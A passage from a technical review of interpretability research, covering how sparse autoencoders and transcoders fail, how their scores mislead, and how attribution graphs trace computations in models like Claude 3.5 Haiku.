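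Most of their tests of descriptions and interventions used GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019. A program produced the descriptions by shortening each activating text to the fewest final tokens that still activated the latent, then trying to replace those tokens with blanks. Switching off one latent mainly affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible output tokens, compared with 60% for one axis of the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues have more direct evidence about Claude than these tests provide about GPT-4, because they intervened on Claude itself.

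### Images, and work since 2024

InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, also has a well-studied family of neurons that detect curves. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, but some angles have no neuron. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers and found latents for several of the missing angles, then used artificial images of curves at many angles to confirm what the latents responded to.

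One neuron in this family responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the combined latent became weaker and the other two became stronger. This could mean that the combined latent was a mistake, or only that a higher penalty favours splitting. Finding out which description the classifier follows would require changing the latents and observing the effect on its later layers. Gorton presents the work as an early report based on examples.

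Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computation, so outside researchers often depend on published collections. The largest collection that Shi and colleagues cover is Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues released in 2024. It contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and training them took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues used SAEs to find circuits in a model with 70 million parameters. About 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This was one of the stronger arguments for using latents rather than neurons until Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons could control the same kind of behaviour. The circuits also depended on the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct, and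 removing that part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Also in 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, which compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. The Matryoshka SAE ranked first on five of them. It requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, so that general concepts keep their own latents. It reconstructed activations with only average accuracy for its sparsity, so the most accurate SAE is not necessarily the best for other purposes.

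### What the usual scores measure

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces. For Claude 3 Sonnet it was at least 65%. The score weights all directions equally, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the area around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE could also reach a perfect score by having a separate latent for every activation vector it might receive. As Gao and colleagues point out, this would use one active latent per token and reveal nothing about the model's structure.

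Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the rebuilt vectors replace the original ones:

(loss with zeros − loss with the SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

Here "loss with zeros" is the model's prediction error when zeros replace the activation vectors. The SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%, but setting the residual stream to zero harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If the original loss were 2 nats per token and the loss with zeros were 12, recovering 98.2% would leave a loss of 2.18. The typical probability of the correct next token would be about 16% lower than before. Gao and colleagues prefer to express the result in terms of computation. GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

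The main SAE for the one-layer model recovered 79%, but this figure is not comparable because that test replaced only the MLP activations with zeros. Some later studies replace activations with their average instead of zeros, which also changes the scale. All these versions of the score are averages over ordinary text, so they can hide a large error on rare inputs. They also don't measure whether anyone can understand the latents.

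Automated description accuracy tests whether a language model can predict a latent's activations from a short description. The score depends on the test texts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on stop" predicts all of its activations but is too broad, and it still scores well if the test contains few other uses of the word.

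A latent can also make the opposite error, often failing to fire when its supposed concept is present. In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) had Claude select texts that were highly relevant to the descriptions of three published Claude 3 Sonnet latents. The latents did not fire at all in most of those texts. If such a latent does not fire, an observer cannot conclude that the concept is absent.

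Even an accurate description does not show that the model uses the latent. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with partly random directions get almost the same description scores as fully trained ones. Gao and colleagues suggest a stricter test that combines two of the scores. They use descriptions to predict the latents, rebuild the activation vectors from these predictions, and measure the model's loss with the rebuilt vectors. In GPT-2 small, the descriptions captured more than the effect of pairs of neighbouring tokens, and larger and sparser SAEs did better.

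Where researchers know what a model should represent, they can compare the latents with it directly. Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 for models trained on records of chess games. For each property of the board, they looked for the latent that detected it best. The best SAE scored 0.48 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.11 for one trained on a model with random weights. Linear probes trained for each property reached 0.98, so the information was in the activations, but the SAE often had no single latent for it.

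Small differences between SAE scores may be noise. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin repeatedly scored the same SAEs with different random seeds in a 2026 audit, and the scores varied by 0.2% to 23%, depending on the metric. In a separate comparison of SAE variants, only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences larger than chance would produce.

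## Where do sparse autoencoders fail?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active latents. The training objective does not measure whether these latents match the features the model uses, and researchers have found several ways an SAE can satisfy the objective with latents that misrepresent those features.

### Splitting

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a mild case in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one SAE had separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Both latents are easy to find, and some observers might prefer the finer distinction.

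Researchers detect splits automatically by training a classifier on the latent that best predicts a property, then adding a second latent. The usual rule, given in *Tree SAE* (2026), counts a split if this raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

The training objective alone can also cause splits. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from only two features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Finer latents therefore don't prove that the underlying features are finer. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found a single yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents, each active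 on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

If latents were basic units, they should not break down further. Leask and Bussmann (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by training a second SAE on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 latents. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in these directions, using about four of its own 2,304 latents for each. In an example from an abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, a latent for Einstein breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the latent's direction can be written as a combination of others, but not that the model treats it as one.

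Smaller SAEs miss some of the information that larger ones capture. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, divides the latents of a larger SAE into those that add new information and those that only describe more sparsely what a smaller SAE already captured. According to Shi and colleagues, adding the latents with new information to the smaller SAE reduced its error by about 10%.

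### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the latent looks correct whenever it is active. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction w₁ and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction w₂, both at strength 1. Since "short" starts with S, its activation vector is w₁ + w₂. An SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

| Token | One latent per feature | With absorption |
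|---|---|---|
| "sun" | S-latent 1 | S-latent 1 |
| "short" | S-latent 1, "short" latent 1 | "short" latent 1.41 |

In the second solution, the "short" latent points along w₁ + w₂, so it already encodes that the word starts with S. The S-latent uses the probe w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 for "sun" but 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The total strength on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41, and the number of active latents falls from two to one. Both kinds of sparsity penalty are therefore lower when the S-latent is inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

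Absorption is caused by the sparsity objective, combined with a hierarchy in which one feature occurs only when another does. Shi and colleagues point out that it happens even when the feature directions are perpendicular, so superposition is not the cause. In a toy test with four features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one could occur only together with another.

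The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead. It had only about a fifth of the S-latent's overlap with a linear probe for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

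Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average score of the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent before switching it off.

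Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. Average rates reached about 35% and rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on three thresholds chosen by hand, and the tests covered only features for a word's first letter. Whatever the exact rate, an observer who reads only the texts that activate a latent cannot notice the cases it misses.

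### Hedging

If a narrow SAE has too few latents for all the features, it can reduce its error by mixing correlated features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this problem hedging.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and "music" appears in 25% of texts and "jazz" in 5%, always together with "music". Both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, and the latent uses its own direction as its probe, with no biases. If the latent points exactly along "music", the average squared error is 0.05, all from missing jazz. If it tilts towards jazz until the jazz part is 0.24 times the music part, the error falls to 0.038, so the SAE has a lower error with a slightly wrong music latent than with a correct one. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on data with these probabilities and found about the same amount of mixing.

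A stronger sparsity penalty does not correct the tilt, because the tilt does not make the latent fire more often. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent instead includes a negative amount of the second feature, and if they are independent, it includes none.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new latents came to represent part of what the old ones had represented. The team subtracted the shift expected from random directions. They found hedging at every SAE size they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and it was much worse at 4,096 latents and below.

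Widening an SAE tends to reduce hedging but worsen absorption, and narrowing it tends to do the reverse. The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption, but its first few latents have to reconstruct activations on their own, so they behave like a narrow SAE, which increases hedging.

Whether a mixed latent is an error also depends on what it is supposed to describe. Shi and colleagues note that a model may itself merge features that usually occur together. An SAE that also merges them would then describe the model correctly.

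### Different latents from different seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

Agreement varies with the SAE. In a control experiment by Leask and colleagues, 94% of the 3,072 latents in one SAE had a close match in another (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions). Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output differed between seeds, while those also trained to reconstruct activations were stable.

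Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) examined which latents fail to reappear from one training run to another. Shi and colleagues report that these latents had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. We would expect this if the latents in each run spanned the same subspace but lay along different axes within it. In that case, the information is stable across runs, but a description of one latent may not apply to any latent in another run.

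Runs can also agree only because they started from the same point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that this shared starting point was used in all the runs of archetypal SAEs, a design with a reputation for stability. With independent starting points, the design had no advantage in stability.

### Dark matter

The part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to rebuild is called dark matter. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how it shrinks as SAEs grow, using published SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give their fitted formula for the unexplained share of the variance, where n is the number of latents:

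0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072. If the trend continued indefinitely, the share would never fall below 18.6%, but that limit is extrapolated from one type of SAE and does not rule out a better method.

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is partly predictable. A linear map from the original activation predicted the error vector with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE. Linear prediction of the error's squared length was even better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger SAEs also tended to have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. Rare features, underestimated feature strengths and features that are active too often to be sparse could all contribute to the error.

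The comparison with training compute described earlier gives a better sense of how much the omission matters to the model than a share of variance does. The errors of the SAE for GPT-4 reduce the model's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

SAE errors also change a model's output more than random errors of the same size do. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) repeated Gurnee's earlier test on an open model with 3 billion parameters. The SAE's errors changed the model's output probabilities about three times as much as random errors did, within Gurnee's range of 2 to 4.5.

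A small part of an activation can have a large effect. In an experiment with the J-lens, Anthropic researchers split the vector for a concept into a part made of a few J-lens directions, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part for that of another concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The experiment did not test whether SAEs miss this small part.

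### Random directions that score well

If high scores show that an SAE has found real features, an SAE with random directions should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs under three separate restrictions. The first kept each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The second fixed the directions at random values, and the third fixed the encoder probes at random values. In each case, they trained everything else as usual.

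The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of the best single latent, and guessing would score 0.5. Fact editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
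|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Probes fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions were also almost as accurate (0.88 compared with 0.90) for the SAE whose directions stayed near their starting point. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

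However, these latents could still learn a lot about real features despite the restriction on their directions. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69, but detection and editing scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68.

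Fully trained SAEs did score significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing, across three layers of two models. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs with fixed random directions were much worse at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

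This is a hard problem, since the k log(n/k) rule for sparse optimisation already gives about 100 dimensions before any constant factor. But when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's result shows that the directions could be found, but the SAE that had found them could not be identified from explained variance.

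### Matching latents that never fire

An SAE can also have a latent whose direction matches a feature but which does not respond to that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, tested for this in a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. The audit presented each feature alone, checked whether the matching latent fired, and measured the effect of switching that latent off.

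A well-trained TopK SAE recovered all 22 features by the usual standard, but two of the matching latents never fired for their features, so switching them off had no effect. In an SAE that allowed too many active latents, 17 of the 22 best matches never fired, but few of those 17 had met the standard, since that design recovered only about 11% of features. In a later rerun with more controlled computation, the second SAE recovered 18 features, and three of the matching latents never fired.

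Both silent matches in the well-trained SAE came from antipodal pairs. The two features in each pair shared a single latent, which could fire only for the feature on its positive side. The other feature still counted as recovered because the standard ignores signs. Keeping the sign would have exposed these two cases, but not the silent matches in the poorly trained SAE that had other causes.

When two features point in opposite directions (an antipodal pair), a latent that never activates for one of them can still produce that feature if it is set to a negative value. A latent can therefore be useful for steering a model even when it is useless for monitoring it. Evidence from real models is limited. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, even with the standard for a match lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired.

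### Simple baselines

Many practical tasks that SAEs are used for can also be done with methods that take less compute. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can detect a named concept, and the difference between average activations with and without the concept gives a direction for steering the model.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary linear probes in conditions where SAEs might be expected to help detection, such as scarce data, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. Adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results either. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority.

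AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), covers 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Five supervised methods detected concepts better than SAE latents did. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently, on a combined scale from 0 to 2:

| Steering method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.89 |
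| Small trained change to the activations | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.17 |

Part of the gap came from how the benchmark chose latents. Shi and colleagues report that when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose them, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still scored below prompting. Choosing latents this way requires labels, which removes one of the SAE's advantages.

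SAE latents can also be better at finding a concept than at changing it. Cassano and colleagues (2026) tested SAE methods for erasing concepts from image generators and found visible artefacts in 43–61% of images, compared with 1–2% for the unmodified generators. When they used one method's latents only to find the affected parts of the image and replaced those parts another way, the share of images with artefacts fell from 57% to 16%.

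These comparisons all start with a concept somebody has named. Unlike a probe, an SAE can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, but the benchmarks don't measure how valuable such discoveries are. Peng and others argue for using SAEs this way in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

### Features that are not single directions

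Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature has one direction and that its strength is the distance along it. The circle of weekdays found in some language models doesn't fit this description, because moving forward two days is a rotation (about 103 degrees if the seven days are evenly spaced).

In another 2025 paper, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small represents days, months and years in circles, and that Mistral 7B does so for days and months. To test whether models use these circles, they replaced only the circular part of an activation with the same part from another prompt. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. They did not test whether GPT-2 small uses its circles, and that model answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

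The circles may also have a simpler origin. Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that compressing twelve ordinary features that tend to occur together can produce a similar circle. If the model's circle arises this way, each month has its own direction, and the circle reflects which months appear in similar texts. A circle alone therefore doesn't show that the model treats the month as a single circular feature.

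An SAE usually covers such a curve with many latents, each responding to a small stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found this with five SAE designs in Llama 3.1 8B. When the curve represented years, most of the SAEs had some latents for decades and others for the last digit. Each latent can be described accurately without revealing the shape they form together. Grouping latents by which ones fired together separated those for colours, days and temperatures, but grouping them by the similarity of their directions did not.

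Claflin questions another assumption, that features combine only by addition. The meaning of "surprise", for example, depends on whether it comes with "birthday" or "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents, then added a second network that predicted the SAE's errors from the latents and the products of pairs of latents.

This reduced the error by 23%, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of the correction. The rest came from a linear correction, which amounts to adjusting the latents' directions, something a better-fitted SAE could have done. When Claflin trained everything together, the products alone achieved 16.5% of the improvement in the model's output probabilities. This is some evidence that interactions matter more for behaviour than for reconstruction.

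Claflin also changed one unit of the added network and found that its effect on word choice depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Because this unit was selected from 7,500 for its sensitivity to that combination, the result needs replication.

### The case for larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer the most developed reply to these criticisms. They argue that much of the variation between SAEs would be expected if a model had a fixed set of "atomic" features and each SAE recovered the most common ones. This view fits the overlap described earlier, where about 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE.

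Peng and colleagues also predict that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough SAE. A small SAE has room for only one latent for a whole family, such as words starting with "a". A medium-sized one saves space by using latents that combine the parent with one child, such as "a" with "ab", so no latent covers the whole family. A large enough SAE has room for separate latents for the parent and each child.

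In Google's Gemini embedding model, an SAE with 512 latents had one that fired on nearly all words starting with "a". With 2,048 latents, the latent closest to matching "a" fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab". With 131,072, a latent for "a" fired on 95% of those "ab" words, and another responded specifically to "ab". Across sets of word beginnings, places and species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had the best average results at every level of the hierarchy.

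Sparsity mattered as well as size. The larger SAEs could use up to 128 latents per text, while the limit for the smaller ones was as low as 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller ones' limit to 128, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost. They conclude that much splitting may come from allowing too few active latents. They suspect that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet was too strong, which would explain why latents for San Francisco landmarks clustered around the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

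This is a good answer to splitting in these models and suggests that hedging should fade as SAEs grow. For example, a latent in a smaller SAE that mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films corresponded to separate latents in the largest one. The reply also partly answers the problems of random directions and seeds. SAEs with independently drawn random directions would rarely match, so agreement between SAEs trained on different texts is a harder test than the usual scores. But 70% of 4,096 is only about 2,900 latents, and their persistence is little evidence of whether the other 128,000 in the largest SAE are stable.

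The guarantee for rare features is weak too. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees that an SAE with m latents recovers only about √m features, up to a constant factor. For 131,072 latents, √m is about 362. Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations, but the rarest features still come last.

The evidence on absorption is mixed. Peng and colleagues prove that, for hierarchies, a large enough SAE will have latents that fire correctly for both parent and child, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs. The results differ partly because of the theorem's assumptions. One is that a child can be stronger than its parent. In the example of "short", the S-latent's activation after absorption is the strength of "starts with S" minus the strength of "short". If "short" can be the stronger of the two, this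 activation would have to be negative, which an SAE does not allow, so absorption no longer gives an exact reconstruction. Peng and colleagues' SAEs also have a fixed budget of active latents rather than a penalty for each one, so if the budget is large enough, turning off the parent latent has no benefit. Whether features in language models meet these conditions is an open question.

Peng and colleagues' reply does not resolve the problem of dark matter, because the theory assumes that features add up exactly to the activation. On curved features, they argue that ordinary features that occur together can produce curves, and they show that small sets of latents can reproduce the curves for dates and colours. Neither this result nor the matching of latents shows which features a model uses, because they did not test the effect of changing any latents.

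Their experiments also used models that turn a whole text into one vector, while most of the failures described here come from language models' token-by-token activations. They suggest testing residual streams next.

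## Do methods that decompose the computation or the weights do better?

A list of active latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't show how a model gets from one to the next. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, switching off either the Kobe Bryant latent or the California latent affected the answer "Sacramento", but this doesn't show whether the first latent led to the second or each affected the answer separately. To trace such steps, researchers have tried imitating a model's layers with networks that are easier to follow, and splitting the model's own weights into simple parts.

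### Transcoders

The MLP layer is the main obstacle to tracing. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE latent is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own activation function. The strength of a connection through these neurons also changes with the input, so no single number describes it. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the strengths of two latents. Raising x from 0 to 1 has no effect if y is 0, but adds 1 to the neuron's output if y is 1.

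A transcoder is a sparse network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output, rather than to rebuild its input as an SAE does. Each transcoder latent has a probe e, which reads from the residual stream, and a direction d, which it writes to the stream. If latent i has strength zᵢ, it adds

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the reading of latent j in a later layer. The first factor depends on the input, but the second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so nobody has to follow the neurons in between.

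Shi and colleagues note several limits of this formula. A positive contribution doesn't show that latent i makes latent j fire, because latent j must also reach a threshold. The formula treats attention as fixed, and it describes the original model only as accurately as the transcoders imitate it. Some connections may also be interference weights, with no useful role in the model.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two other models. Gemma Scope found that transcoders did worse than SAEs in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that it compared. Both papers mention differences in tuning as a possible explanation.

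Training a separate transcoder for every layer can produce long, repetitive chains. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one seven-step chain consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. In an example graph, this shortened the average path between prompt and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

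The shorter paths can leave out real steps. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other in later layers. The cross-layer version showed none of this. If the original model works like the per-layer version, the cross-layer version's simpler account is less faithful.

### From a prompt to a graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the parts of a prompt lead to a particular next token. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

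1. They run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales activation vectors. They hold both fixed from then on.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder. At each layer and token, they add a correction equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. They draw a node for each prompt token, each active latent, each correction (an error node) and each likely next token.
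4. They connect the nodes. The weight of a connection is the strength of the source times its fixed effect on the target, added up over all routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns.
5. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining latents by hand and group those that play the same role.

The corrections make the version with error nodes give exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. They would do this even if the transcoder were very inaccurate, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

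To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the connections and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of connections, the influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + …

For example, if a Texas latent supplies 60% of the input to a latent for saying "Austin", and the second latent supplies 50% of the input to the output "Austin", the path has strength 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

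### How much the graphs capture

Without the corrections, the imitation is much less accurate. In an 18-layer test model, the largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest tokens.

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. An average of 235 latents were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

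Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. It was 0.61 in an example graph built with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents, so about 39% of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, and it was 0.80 for the same graph. A graph of the same prompt built with per-layer transcoders had a similar completeness score (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37.

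Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

One of the successes was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, and the word "capital" activated latents for saying a capital. The Texas latents and the latents for saying a capital together activated latents for saying "Austin". The graph also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

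Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on Haiku itself by setting groups of latents to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They also took the California latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state.

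The interventions on latents were a partly circular test of the graph, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and effects on latents before that layer therefore have to agree with the graph's direct connections. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

In more systematic tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence between pairs of latents in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier latent. When they made the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

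### What the graphs leave out

Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents on the "B" option but did not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

Error nodes can also hide the most important part of a computation. When a user used scrambled spelling to ask for password-stealing software, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest the transcoder did poorly because the prompt was unlike its training data.

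Sometimes an answer depends on a latent that is not active. Haiku has latents for declining to answer, and latents for familiar names can suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer about someone, researchers may need to know what kept the "can't answer" latents inactive. The graphs include only active latents by default, so the researchers had to find the inactive ones by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

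Transcoders have the same splitting problem as SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had narrower latents. Grouping latents by hand helps, but the groups depend on the researchers' judgement.

### Replications and disputes

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, August 2025) reports that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

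One of their experiments shows that imitating a model's output more closely does not necessarily improve the graph. They fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to match the original model's output probabilities. This reduced the difference between the two sets of probabilities from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

Ameisen and colleagues also question how well transcoders represent arithmetic. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contained one pathway for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. The second pathway used a latent that works like an addition-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. When they suppressed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to itself in the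 last place would have given 92.

Some language models represent numbers on a spiral, which lets them add by rotation, but the transcoders broke this structure into separate table entries. Each entry can be accurate while the list misses the general method. A graph also traces only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so researchers have to compare many prompts to learn how the model computes x + y.

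Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders are needed. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure, even after setting weak neuron activations to zero. Arora and colleagues later used a different way of estimating each neuron's effect and traced sparse circuits directly in the neurons.

### Splitting the weights

A transcoder usually has far more units than the layer it imitates, so it may reach the same output by a different computation. Parameter decomposition avoids this by writing the model's own weights as a sum of simple pieces. The simplest useful piece of a weight matrix has the form

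u vᵀ,

which reads its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Suppose one piece reads "French" and makes "le" more likely, while another reads "legal text" and makes "hereby" more likely. If the two reading directions are perpendicular, the second piece does nothing on a French recipe, and removing it would not change the output. The number of pieces can exceed the number of rows and columns in the matrix, so the method can handle features in superposition.

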